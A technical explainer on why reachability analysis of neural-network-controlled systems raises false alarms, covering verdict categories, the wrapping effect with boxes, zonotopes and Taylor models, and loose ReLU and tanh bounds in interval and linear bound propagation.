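# False alarms in reachability analysis of neural network controllers

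## Closed-loop reachability and what counts as a false alarm

Reachability analysis can prove that a control system stays out of dangerous states. An engineer specifies where the system may start and which states it must never enter, and a program computes a set that contains every state the system could occupy over a given period. If that set contains no forbidden states, the proof covers infinitely many starting states, which no number of simulated runs can do. Much recent work applies the method to systems that a neural network controls, such as braking cars, drones and docking spacecraft. The ARCH-COMP competition has a category that compares tools for this task every year, and it reached its eighth edition in 2026 (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

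The computed set is nearly always larger than the true one, so it can overlap the forbidden states even if the system never reaches them. A false alarm occurs when this overlap keeps the program from certifying a safe system.

### One trip round the loop

In a closed loop, a physical system (the plant) and a controller act on each other. At fixed intervals, the controller samples the plant's state and the neural network turns the sample into a command, which stays constant until the next sample while the plant keeps moving. Engineers call this sample-and-hold. In the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, the interval, or control period, ranges from 0.02 seconds for a pole balancing on a cart to one second for a docking spacecraft.

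Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write one trip round the loop as

$$x_{k+1} = P(x_k, N(x_k)),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $N$ is the network and $P$ is the plant. Real systems also suffer disturbances, so one state can have many successors. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use a step that returns a set:

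$$next(x) = \{\, x + (F(x) + B\,u(x) + \epsilon)\,\delta \;:\; \epsilon \in E \,\}.$$

Here $F$ describes how the plant moves without control, $u(x)$ is the network's command, the matrix $B$ determines which parts of the state the command affects, $\epsilon$ is a disturbance from an allowed set $E$, and $\delta$ is the step length.

The emergency braking benchmark of Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, is a concrete case. A car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its state is the distance $d$ to that vehicle and its own speed $v$, and twenty times a second a network looks at a camera image and chooses a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1. With the constants that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, read from the released model, one step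 is

$$d' = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v' = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u).$$

At 20 m/s the car covers one metre per step and loses between 0.13 and 0.40 m/s, depending on the brakes. The uncertainty comes from the image, which a generative network produces in place of a camera. The image for a given distance varies with four numbers that the model redraws at every step, so even a single starting state can lead to many trajectories.

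### A check that works in one direction

The reachable set is the set of all states the closed loop can actually be in at a given time, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance. It grows out of the initial set $R_0$ by repeated application of the step, $R_{k+1} = next(R_k)$, where $next$ of a set collects the successors of all its members. Write $U$ for the unsafe set, the states that the specification forbids. The system is safe over $T$ steps exactly when

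$$R_k \cap U = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } k = 0, 1, \dots, T.$$

In the braking benchmark, $U$ contains the states where the distance has reached zero and the car is still moving, and $T$ is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds.

Tools do not have the true reachable set $R_k$, so they compute and test an enclosure $\hat R_k$ that is guaranteed to contain it, $\hat R_k \supseteq R_k$. If $\hat R_k$ misses $U$ at every step, the system is safe, since $R_k \cap U \subseteq \hat R_k \cap U = \emptyset$. If $\hat R_k$ intersects $U$, the test is inconclusive, because the shared states may belong to $R_k$ or only to the surplus around it. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, states explicitly that an inconclusive result does not imply an unsafe system. The same reasoning applies to benchmarks that also require the system to arrive in a goal region. An enclosure that lies inside the goal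 proves arrival, but one that extends outside it proves nothing.

Suppose a robot starts somewhere in a small square, drives past a box to reach its goal, and comes no closer than 10 centimetres to the box on any path it can take. If the enclosure overshoots the true paths by 5 centimetres, the analysis proves that the robot avoids the box. If it overshoots by 15, the enclosure overlaps the box and the proof fails, even though the robot, network and box are the same. ARCH-COMP has a benchmark like this, and in 2026 the tools gave different results on it. For one of its two controllers, Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach could not verify the robot, while CORA could by repeatedly splitting the starting square, and CROWN-Reach could after cutting the square into 640 pieces.

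The surplus comes mainly from simple shapes that fit the true set badly, loose bounds on the network, and error that carries over from step to step.

An analysis is sound if its "verified" verdict is never wrong for the model it analyses. Soundness is demanding because it must hold despite rounding in the computer's arithmetic. *Stochastic World Models*, by Akinwande and colleagues, explicitly does not claim soundness against floating-point error in the software library that computes its bounds. Soundness also places no limit on false alarms, so a program that flagged every system would be sound but useless.

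### Why the exact set is out of reach

In general, nobody can eliminate the surplus by computing $R_k$ exactly. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network-controlled loop, whether the loop ever reaches a given target set. Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a minimal abstract computer with a short program and two counters. Whether such a machine ever halts is known to be undecidable. They build a network of ReLU neurons (units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise) that takes the machine's current line number and counter values and outputs the next ones. The plant only stores the network's output and feeds it back, so each trip round the loop executes one instruction. An algorithm that could decide whether the loop reaches the STOP line could therefore also decide whether the machine halts. The construction uses only a single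 starting state and a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

That proof concerns loops that run for an unlimited number of steps, whereas practical analyses fix a horizon $T$. A ReLU network maps a region with flat faces to finitely many such regions, so with a fixed horizon and an equally simple plant, the exact reachable set is computable in principle. But checking even one pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete, and the number of regions can multiply at every step. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) therefore treats exact reachable sets as intractable. When the plant is nonlinear, as aircraft and pendulums are, exact reachability is undecidable in general, even without a network in the loop. Both *POLAR-Express* (2023) and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) give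 this undecidability as their reason for computing a sound superset.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

The ARCH-COMP result tables use three marks. "Verified" means that the tool found an enclosure that meets the specification. "Falsified" means that it found a trajectory of the analysed model that violates the specification. "Unknown" means that it found neither. In the sister competition for networks in isolation, when tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only with a valid counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They award zero points for a timeout, a runtime error or an "unknown".

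Some programs have only two outputs. Rober and How's algorithm returns "true" if it proves safety and "false" if the enclosure still conflicts with an obstacle at the end of the run. Because the check is one-way, "false" means that safety was not proved and does not imply that the system is unsafe.

An "unknown" can cover four quite different situations.

An "unknown" result may be a false alarm, but only a proof of safety can show that it was. In one ARCH-COMP instance, a network must keep a double pendulum within limits. CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds, while CROWN-Reach proved the same instance safe in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 825. These proofs show that there was no violation for CORA to find, so its result was a false alarm.

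An unconfirmed alarm may also be a real violation that nobody has found yet. Cai and colleagues divided the braking benchmark's starting states into 10,000 cells, ran 5,000 simulations in each, and found violations in 3,463 of them. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues determined whether each cell contained a violation, and 3,464 did. The earlier analysis had left the additional cell inconclusive.

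A result can also be unresolved because the analysis ran out of time. VNN-COMP stops each run at a preset limit, and a longer limit might have produced either answer. In an extreme case, Akinwande and colleagues list 1,825 cells as unresolved in the colour-image version of the braking benchmark, but they had not yet analysed 1,822 of them.

Finally, the tool may have crashed. Rober and How tested several methods on a wheeled robot that has to pass two round obstacles over 52 steps. Their own method proved the robot safe in about nine seconds. Another finished in under ten seconds without a proof, which is a false alarm because the robot is safe. A third ran out of memory on a 32-gigabyte computer. Readers could not tell the crash from the false alarm in a table that had a single symbol for failure. The results table in *Closing the Loop* uses such a symbol, a cross that means "error or too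 imprecise".

An analysis raises an alarm only if it produces an enclosure that touches the unsafe set. A timeout or crash before that point is missing information, and counting it as an alarm, true or false, inflates the total. A flagged region is undecided if there is neither a known violation nor a proof of safety. The spacecraft docking benchmark is undecided because CORA's enclosure diverges over time while its simulations look stable, and JuliaReach can prove safety only for a version with a smaller range of starting speeds.

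### Errors that are not false alarms

Whether an alarm is false depends on the model under analysis, and a small change to the model can reverse the answer. In the single pendulum benchmark from ARCH-COMP, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from half a second to one second after the start. Three tools verified this for the sample-and-hold loop. A fourth, immrax, can only handle a network that acts continuously, and under that assumption a simulation from one corner of the initial set violates the specification. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, replaces the pendulum's smooth motion with discrete steps of 0.05 seconds, and the specification fails there too. Neither of these two results is a false alarm, despite the proof for the original loop, because each is a real violation in a different model.

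The larger gap is between any model and the real machine. In the braking benchmark, all verdicts concern a car whose controller receives computer-generated images. Cai and colleagues state that safety under their image generator does not guarantee safety on the road. Akinwande and colleagues compared the generator's output with simulated camera frames and found that it matched the scene's average brightness but lost its structure. A proof that is correct for the model can therefore be wrong for the car, and a violation in the model may never occur on a road. Tighter bounds fix neither problem, because they only bring the enclosure closer to the model's reachable set.

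A missed violation is another kind of mistake. Falsification searches for a real violation by simulation, and it can miss one that exists, as it did in that one braking cell. A sound analysis still cannot verify such a cell, because the enclosure contains the violating trajectory and so intersects the unsafe set. But if someone takes the failed search as proof of safety, they will wrongly count the cell as a false alarm.

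### States, cells and instances

The number of false alarms depends on the unit being counted. The smallest unit is a single starting state. A cell is a small box of starting states that the tool analyses separately. In the braking benchmark, each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed. An instance is a whole verification problem, which Ladner and colleagues define as a network, a specification and a time limit. They define a benchmark as a set of related instances.

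One violating trajectory falsifies a cell, even if nearly every other start in it is safe. Akinwande and colleagues deliberately mark the whole cell unsafe so that the region they certify contains no unsafe start. Some safe states are therefore marked unsafe without being counted as false alarms. A falsified cell also doesn't show that the controller did anything wrong. With the benchmark's constants, a car at 20 m/s needs about 25 metres to stop under full braking, and the grid includes starts at that speed with 10 metres to go.

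The effect is stronger with instances. The ARCH-COMP airplane may start anywhere in a six-variable box. JuliaReach falsified the instance from one corner of that box, where a violation occurs within seven control periods. The verdict "falsified" is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the box is dangerous.

Splitting the initial set also changes the totals. CROWN-Reach verified a quadrotor by dividing its initial set into 1,024 pieces. A tool that tried the whole set at once and failed would add one "unknown" to the table. A tool that verified 1,000 of the pieces and failed on the rest would add 24 if each piece were counted, even though it had certified far more. The inconclusive rate also depends on the denominator. The 3,868 braking cells that Cai and colleagues left inconclusive are 38.7% of the grid, but 59% of the cells in which their simulations had found no violation.

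## The wrapping effect

The simplest way to store an enclosure is as a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, which takes only two numbers per coordinate. True reachable sets turn, shear and bend as the system moves, so they seldom fit such a box. If an analysis draws a new box around the set at every step and continues from that box, the extra space in the box carries over to the next step and grows. Mathematicians call this growth the wrapping effect. It can occur even without a neural network, a disturbance or rounding error.

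Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, dates the discovery of the wrapping effect to the early 1960s. Researchers were then starting to use interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, to put guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. According to *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (2025), Ramon Moore pointed out the effect, and experts have regarded reducing it as essential ever since.

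### A square that turns

*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) works through Moore's classic example, a frictionless oscillator with $x' = y$ and $y' = -x$. Its state circles the origin once every $2\pi$ units of time, and a set of starting states rotates without changing shape or size.

Take an upright square of width $w$ and turn it by an angle $a$. One pair of sides now spans $w|\cos a|$ horizontally and the other pair spans $w|\sin a|$, so the tightest upright box around the turned square has width

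$$w\,(|\cos a| + |\sin a|).$$

When a square of reachable states rotates by 45 degrees, the box around it is $\sqrt 2$ times as wide as the square. The box's four corners, which make up half its area, contain no reachable states. The analysis keeps only the box, so the next step rotates these empty corners along with the reachable states and encloses the result in a larger box. After eight such rotations, the true square is back where it started, but the box is $(\sqrt 2)^8 = 16$ times as wide.

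In Zhang and Yap's version, the square is 0.1 wide and centred at (1, 0). The final box is 1.6 wide, so it covers every $x$ from 0.2 to 1.8. If the specification forbids $x \ge 1.5$, the analysis raises an alarm, although no trajectory gets further than 1.06 from the origin.

In ordinary simulation, a shorter time step usually means a smaller error. Here it makes matters worse. With $n$ equal steps per turn, the width grows by $(\cos\frac{2\pi}{n} + \sin\frac{2\pi}{n})^n$ for $n \ge 4$:

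| Steps per turn | Angle per step | Width factor per step | Width factor per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.414 | 16 |
| 36 | 10° | 1.158 | 199 |
| 360 | 1° | 1.017 | 480 |

Four steps leave the square's size unchanged only because a quarter turn carries an upright square onto an upright square. A step through a small angle $h$ multiplies the side length by $\cos h + \sin h$, which is close to $1 + h$. As the number of steps $n$ increases, the growth over a full turn therefore approaches $\lim_{n \to \infty} (1 + 2\pi/n)^n = e^{2\pi}$, or about 535.

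The same number comes out if the box grows continuously. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, bound the growth rate of boxes with a quantity called the matrix measure,

$$\mu_\infty(A) = \max_i \Big( A_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} |A_{ij}| \Big).$$

The measure equals 1 for the oscillator, so a box can widen like $e^t$ during a turn, which takes $2\pi$ units of time. Friction that shrinks the true set at rate $\lambda$ lowers the measure to $1 - \lambda$, so the boxes stop growing only once $\lambda$ reaches 1. An oscillator with that much friction loses 99.8% of its amplitude in a single turn, far more than most oscillators in engineering.

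### The exact condition for a linear system

For any linear system $x(t+1) = A\,x(t)$, the growth of the boxes follows a simple rule. Let $r_j$ be the half-width of the current box in coordinate $j$. Coordinate $i$ of the next state is $\sum_j A_{ij} x_j$, and each $x_j$ can vary by $r_j$ in either direction, independently of the others. The sum is furthest from its centre when every term has the same sign, so

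$$r_i(t+1) = \sum_j |A_{ij}|\, r_j(t), \qquad \text{or} \qquad r(t+1) = |A|\, r(t),$$

where $|A|$ is the matrix $A$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. After $t$ steps the half-widths are $|A|^t r(0)$. The tightest box around the true set has half-widths $|A^t|\, r(0)$. In $A^t$ positive and negative contributions can cancel before anyone takes absolute values, while in $|A|^t$ they never can.

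The long-run behaviour depends on the spectral radius $\rho$, the largest absolute value of a matrix's eigenvalues. The system is stable, meaning every trajectory shrinks to zero, exactly when $\rho(A) < 1$. The boxes shrink to zero exactly when $\rho(|A|) < 1$, which is a stricter condition because $\rho(|A|)$ is never smaller than $\rho(A)$. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) describes the same gap for systems with a constant input, where the iteration converges in real arithmetic if $\rho(A) < 1$ but may diverge in interval arithmetic if $\rho(|A|) > 1$.

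Suppose that each step turns the state by 45 degrees and multiplies it by 0.8. Then

$$A = 0.8 \begin{pmatrix} \cos 45^\circ & -\sin 45^\circ \\ \sin 45^\circ & \cos 45^\circ \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho(A) = 0.8, \qquad \rho(|A|) = 0.8\sqrt 2 \approx 1.13.$$

After 20 steps, the true set has shrunk to $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of its original size. The box has grown by a factor of $1.13^{20}$, or about 12, and is 1,024 times as wide as it needs to be.

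Suppose the system starts in a square of half-width 1 around the origin, and any state whose first coordinate is 5 or more is forbidden. The first coordinate never exceeds $\sqrt 2$ on any trajectory, but the box crosses 5 at step 14, which causes a false alarm. If the threshold is raised from 5 to a million, the false alarm still occurs, at step 112. Whenever $\rho(|A|)$ exceeds 1 and the starting box has positive width in every coordinate, the boxes eventually outgrow any bounded safe set.

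Rotation isn't essential. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, gives the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 6.2 & -3.8 \\ 6.3 & -3.7 \end{pmatrix},$$

which describes motion near an unstable resting point. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so in the long run real uncertainty doubles at each step. The rows of $|A|$ both add up to 10, so the boxes grow tenfold.

Some systems have no wrapping effect. If no entry of $A$ is negative, then $|A| = A$ and the boxes stay as tight as possible. Without the controller, the braking car's matrix has ones on the diagonal and only one other nonzero entry, −0.05, which represents speed reducing distance. Although that entry is negative, $|A|^t = |A^t|$ still holds, so these boxes also stay as tight as possible.

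Feedback can spoil this. Suppose a controller adds 0.1 to the braking command for every metre by which the gap closes. The next speed then depends on the distance, with coefficient $0.05 \times 5.40 \times 0.1 = 0.027$, and the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.05 \\ 0.027 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two off-diagonal entries now have opposite signs, as in a rotation. In the long run, boxes grow by 3.7% per step under this matrix, while the true set grows by less than 0.1%. The plant alone therefore poorly predicts how much wrapping a closed loop will produce.

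### Coordinates that turn with the set

Upright boxes fit a rotating set badly, so a program can rotate the box with the set. It stores the set as $\{c + B s\}$, where $c$ is the centre, $s$ ranges over a fixed box and the columns of the matrix $B$ give the directions of the set's edges. A linear step with matrix $A$ replaces $c$ with $Ac$ and $B$ with $AB$, and leaves the range of $s$ unchanged. If $A$ is a rotation, a square stays a square and is no larger after a full turn.

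The trouble comes from the new error that each step adds through rounding, disturbances or neglected curvature. This error usually takes the form of a small upright box. To include it in the stored set, the program has to express it in the tilted coordinates by multiplying it by the inverse of $B$. Many systems stretch every direction towards the same line, so the columns of $B$ become nearly parallel and the stored set becomes a sliver. A sliver of that shape may have to be enormous to cover even a tiny upright box.

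Rudolf Lohner's method avoids slivers by keeping the axes perpendicular. At each step it splits $AB$ into a matrix $Q$ with perpendicular columns and a triangular matrix $R$ (the QR decomposition), and it uses the columns of $Q$ as the new axes. Enclosing a small error box along perpendicular axes enlarges the set only slightly. However, the program must also enclose the sheared set in a rectangle along those axes, which causes wrapping again, though usually less of it. Under a pure rotation the set doesn't shear, so this step adds no wrapping error.

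Zhang and Yap tested this on Moore's oscillator. They asked for a collection of small boxes that covers the true set and extends no more than 0.02 beyond it. With Lohner-type propagation, 85 boxes were enough at all nine checkpoints over a full turn. When the program instead enclosed the set directly in new boxes at each step, it needed more and more boxes over time. Programs often represent the set in two parts. For example, *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (2015) keeps the main part in one parallelepiped and collects the thin new errors in a separate part, whose axes come from the QR decomposition.

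*A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* describes Lohner's transformation as the technique that experts consider best. Kühn agrees that it handles pure rotations very well, but finds that its overestimation grows linearly with time for average problems and exponentially for one simple example.

A test in Neumaier's review shows how severely wrapping can inflate an enclosure. Lohner ran his program AWA on a system whose orbits are all periodic, starting from a single point very close to an unstable equilibrium. The enclosure was accurate to 0.01 for roughly one period. Soon afterwards, when the program broke down, the enclosure was about 392 units wide in the first coordinate, although the true orbit stays between −2.2 and 2.2. Some of the early growth was real, since trajectories near an unstable point separate quickly, but no orbit that starts nearby travels far enough to account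 for the final width.

### Zonotopes

Kühn proposed a more flexible shape. A zonotope consists of all points

$$c + s_1 g_1 + s_2 g_2 + \dots + s_k g_k, \qquad -1 \le s_j \le 1,$$

where the vectors $g_j$ are called generators. Two perpendicular generators give a rectangle, and further ones produce polygons with more sides, always symmetric about the centre. A linear map turns a zonotope into another zonotope, since it only has to act on $c$ and on each generator. To add a box of new errors, the program appends the box's edges to the list of generators. Neither operation creates any surplus, so for a linear system with box-shaped disturbances the enclosure is exact apart from rounding.

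But the list of generators grows at every step. In the braking benchmark, two generators describe the starting cell and each of the 238 steps would add two more, for a total of 478. The program must transform every generator in the list at each step, so the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. Practical tools therefore limit the list by replacing some generators with a box that encloses them. This operation, called order reduction, reintroduces the wrapping effect.

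How fast the wrapping effect returns depends on which generators go into the box. Kühn considers a program that keeps its generators in two blocks and always boxes the smaller one. The blocks take turns being smaller, so the program boxes each about every second step, and the surplus still grows exponentially. Kühn's "cascade" rule boxes small, recent blocks often and the largest block rarely. He proves that with $m$ blocks, the surplus after $n$ steps is at most of the order of $\exp(c\,n^{1/m})$, where $c$ depends on $m$. With three blocks, 1,000 steps give an exponent of $10c$. The proof assumes that the system's own motion doesn't amplify errors without limit, so it covers the turning square but not Neumaier's unstable point.

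### Sets that bend

Parallelepipeds and zonotopes are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of their points stays inside, but nonlinear systems can produce sets that are not convex. Zhang and Yap illustrate this with an example from Eijgenraam's work on interval methods, $x' = 0$ and $y' = x^2$, starting from the line segment between $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. After one unit of time, the segment has become the parabola $y = x^2$ between $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Any convex set that contains both ends must also contain the point $(0, 1)$ halfway between them, but every point the system reaches differs from $(0, 1)$ by at least 0.618 in $x$ or $y$. If a small obstacle is at $(0, 1)$, every analysis that uses one convex enclosure will raise a false alarm, however precise its arithmetic.

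A collection of small boxes can follow the curve, but a closer fit takes many more boxes. Zhang and Yap needed 213 boxes to stay within 0.3 of the curve and 46,421 to stay within 0.02.

A Taylor model stores the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small box, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. The parabola is $(s, s^2)$ for $s$ between −1 and 1, with a remainder of zero. The formulas become long in high dimensions. A general polynomial of degree 3 in 12 variables has 455 coefficients, and a drone model with 12 state variables needs one such polynomial for each variable.

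Neumaier shows that Taylor models remove much of the wrapping caused by bending, but not the wrapping caused by linear maps. The remainder is an axis-aligned box, so each step still multiplies its vector of half-widths by at least $|A|$. Under repeated 45-degree rotations, a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ grows past 0.01 after 94 steps. Near his unstable point, where the remainder grows about tenfold per step, the enclosure becomes useless much sooner.

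Kyoko Makino and Martin Berz, who did much to popularise Taylor models, combined them with shrink wrapping, which enlarges the polynomial part slightly until it covers the remainder, so that the remainder can be reset to almost zero. Neumaier credits shrink wrapping for the very small wrapping effect in their calculations of asteroid orbits. He also points out that it generalises the method of tilted parallelepipeds, and it works poorly in similar cases, when a system stretches some directions much faster than others.

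Polynomial zonotopes combine the two ideas. They allow products and powers of the multipliers $s_j$, so $s$ can multiply one generator and $s^2$ another, which again gives the parabola exactly. But nonlinear steps keep adding terms, and if a tool merges the smaller ones into a simple convex shape to save memory, it reintroduces some wrapping.

### Wrapping in tools for neural networks

The wrapping effect also occurs inside a network, with layers in place of time steps. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies an activation function. A program that bounds every neuron separately encloses each layer's output in an axis-aligned box, and the matrix step multiplies the vector of half-widths by the matrix of the weights' absolute values. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports that these boxes grow exponentially with the number of layers, and that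 this is why the method fails to certify normally trained networks.

*Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) separates the over-approximation in a closed-loop system caused by a badly fitting set shape from that caused by loose bounds on the network. The method improves the fit by choosing new directions for the enclosing polytope's faces at every step, based on the network's weights and the plant's dynamics. Better shapes cannot tighten loose bounds on the network, so a tool with an excellent set representation can still raise false alarms.

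Upright boxes nevertheless remain in use, because they are cheap and fit well with fast software for bounding networks. CLIPPER, the tool that Akinwande and colleagues introduced in *Closing the Loop*, reports every reachable set as one. The comparison with CORA, which uses zonotopes, is instructive on three benchmarks in which a vehicle changes its heading. Both tools proved all three safe, but CLIPPER took longer:

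| Benchmark | CLIPPER (boxes) | CORA (zonotopes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation 1 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation 2 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |

Akinwande and colleagues name wrapping as the likely reason. As the heading turns, the reachable set turns with it, and CLIPPER has to refine its enclosures more to compensate, which takes time. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by running the same tool with a different set shape, and the two programs differ in many other ways. On Navigation 1, CLIPPER even produced the tighter final enclosure. All three proofs succeeded, so wrapping only increased CLIPPER's computing time on these benchmarks.

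Richer shapes require more computation. In the same comparison, CORA produced no usable result for the 12-variable airplane or the six-variable attitude control problem, while CLIPPER handled both. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's failures to a set representation whose computational demands grow with the number of state variables and the size of the network.

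## Loose bounds on the network's activations

At every control step, an analyser has to bound the commands that the network can give for any state in the current enclosure. The enclosure contains infinitely many states, so the analyser passes the whole set through the network, layer by layer, and computes bounds for every neuron. These bounds are always valid, but they usually allow commands that the network never gives.

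### Intervals

Interval propagation, which bounds every neuron separately, is the simplest method. It computes the smallest and largest possible values of a neuron's weighted sum by setting each input to the end of its range that minimizes or maximizes the sum. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to these two values gives the neuron's output interval.

Two neurons are enough to show what goes wrong. The absolute value is a small ReLU network,

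$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

and for $x$ between −1 and 1 its true range is [0, 1]. Each neuron's output lies in [0, 1], so interval propagation gives [0, 2] for the sum. An output of 2 would need $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ at the same time. The interval for each neuron is exact, and the error arises only in the addition, because the two intervals carry no record that both neurons depend on the same $x$.

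More layers make this worse. If later layers subtract 0.5 from $|x|$ and take the absolute value, then subtract 0.25 and take the absolute value again, the true range shrinks from [0, 1] to [0, 0.5] to [0, 0.25]. Interval propagation gives [0, 2] at all three stages, which is 2, then 4, then 8 times too wide.

### Straight lines around a bend

Linear bound propagation avoids this by bounding each neuron's output between two linear functions of its input, so that the bounds remain functions of $x$. Weighted sums are already linear, so they need no approximation. In a ReLU network, over-approximation occurs only at neurons whose behaviour is uncertain (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*).

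Suppose a neuron's input lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the output equals the input, and if $u \le 0$, the output is zero. In either case, a single line describes the neuron exactly. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is called unstable. Its graph bends at zero, so no single line matches it over the whole interval.

The graph of ReLU is convex, so the line between its end points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$ never falls below it:

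$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

To the left of zero, ReLU is flat and the line rises, so the gap between them grows. To the right, the gap is $-l\,(u-x)/(u-l)$, which shrinks to nothing at $u$. The gap is therefore largest at $x = 0$, where it equals

$$\frac{-u\,l}{u-l}.$$

On [−1, 1] the gap is 0.5. An interval of width $w$ has the largest gap, $w/4$, when it is centered on zero. Doubling both endpoints doubles the gap.

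Any line $ax$ with $0 \le a \le 1$ is a valid lower bound. The line with $a = 0$ is exact for negative inputs and too low by up to $u$ for positive ones, while the line with $a = 1$ is exact for positive inputs and too low by up to $-l$ for negative ones. The area between the line and ReLU is $\tfrac12\big((1-a)u^2 + a\,l^2\big)$, which is smallest when $a = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and when $a = 0$ otherwise. CROWN, the method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), uses this rule.

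Applied to $|x|$ on [−1, 1], the two upper lines add up to

$$\frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1,$$

and the two lower lines to $x + (-x) = 0$. The result is [0, 1], the true range. The $x$ terms cancel, which intervals cannot reproduce.

### Zonotopes and smooth activations

A zonotope needs a slightly different relaxation, with the same slope above and below. Both lines have slope $\lambda = u/(u-l)$, and together they form a band of constant height:

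$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \in \lambda x + \mu + [-\mu, \mu], \qquad \mu = \frac{-u\,l}{2(u-l)}.$$

The analyser multiplies that neuron's entry in every existing generator by $\lambda$ and appends a new generator of length $\mu$ for the error. The height of the band is the ReLU gap described earlier, so it also grows in proportion to the interval's width. On [−1, 1], the band runs from $x/2$ to $x/2 + 0.5$. At $x = -1$ it includes −0.5, although ReLU never outputs a negative number.

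Requiring equal slopes can loosen the bounds. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that has this requirement, on large ReLU networks that classify images. They measured how far an image could change while each method could still prove that the label stayed the same. CROWN's certified distances were 19% to 26% larger.

Tanh and sigmoid are smooth and curve everywhere except at zero. For positive inputs, both curve downwards, so a tangent gives the upper bound and the line between the curve's end points gives the lower bound. For negative inputs, the two lines swap roles. If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it on the positive side, while the lower line starts at the right end and touches it on the negative side.

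If a smooth function's second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size, then on an interval of width $w$ both the line between the end points and the tangent at the midpoint stay within $Mw^2/8$ of the curve. $M$ is about 0.77 for tanh and 0.096 for sigmoid. Halving the width of a narrow interval cuts this bound on the gap to a quarter, whereas the gap for an unstable ReLU neuron with zero at the same relative position only halves. Tanh also has a smaller gap on very wide intervals, because an analyser can always use the constant bounds −1 and 1, which keep the gap to at most 2, while the ReLU gap has no upper limit.

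### Why the loss compounds

The analyser bounds the output of a deeper network by working backwards. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with one of its two lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until it has a linear expression in the network's inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute.

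An example from Yang and colleagues shows how much a single unstable neuron can matter. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 2.5).$$

The property to prove is $y_2 > y_1$. It holds everywhere, since $y_2 - y_1$ never falls below 0.5. Intervals give $y_2 \ge 0.5$ and $y_1 \le 2$, hence a difference of at least −1.5, which proves nothing. With linear bounds, the second neuron is stable and therefore exact. The first has inputs from −2 to 2, so $y_1 \le (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$ and

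$$y_2 - y_1 \;\ge\; 0.5\,x_1 + 1.5\,x_2 + 1.5 \;\ge\; -0.5.$$

This is better, but the proof still fails.

In a larger network, backward propagation gives each neuron a coefficient, which multiplies that neuron's gap in the output bound. The bound adds up these contributions from all unstable neurons, even if no single input brings every neuron to its worst case.

The intervals $[l, u]$ are a second source of growth. The analyser has to compute them from the relaxations of earlier layers before it can draw any lines. Loose bounds early in the network therefore widen the intervals later on, and each later gap grows with them. Some neurons that never switch then appear unstable, so the analyser has to relax them as well.

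### Optimising the slopes

CROWN's rule for the lower line minimises the area at each neuron separately, which does not always give the tightest bound on the output. On [−1, 0.9], for example, the first neuron of the $|x|$ network has $u = 0.9$, which is smaller than $|l| = 1$, so the rule sets $a = 0$. For the second neuron the inequality is reversed, so the rule sets $a = 1$. The lower bound on $|x|$ becomes $0 + (-x)$, which is −0.9 at $x = 0.9$. With equal slopes on both neurons, the bound would be 0.

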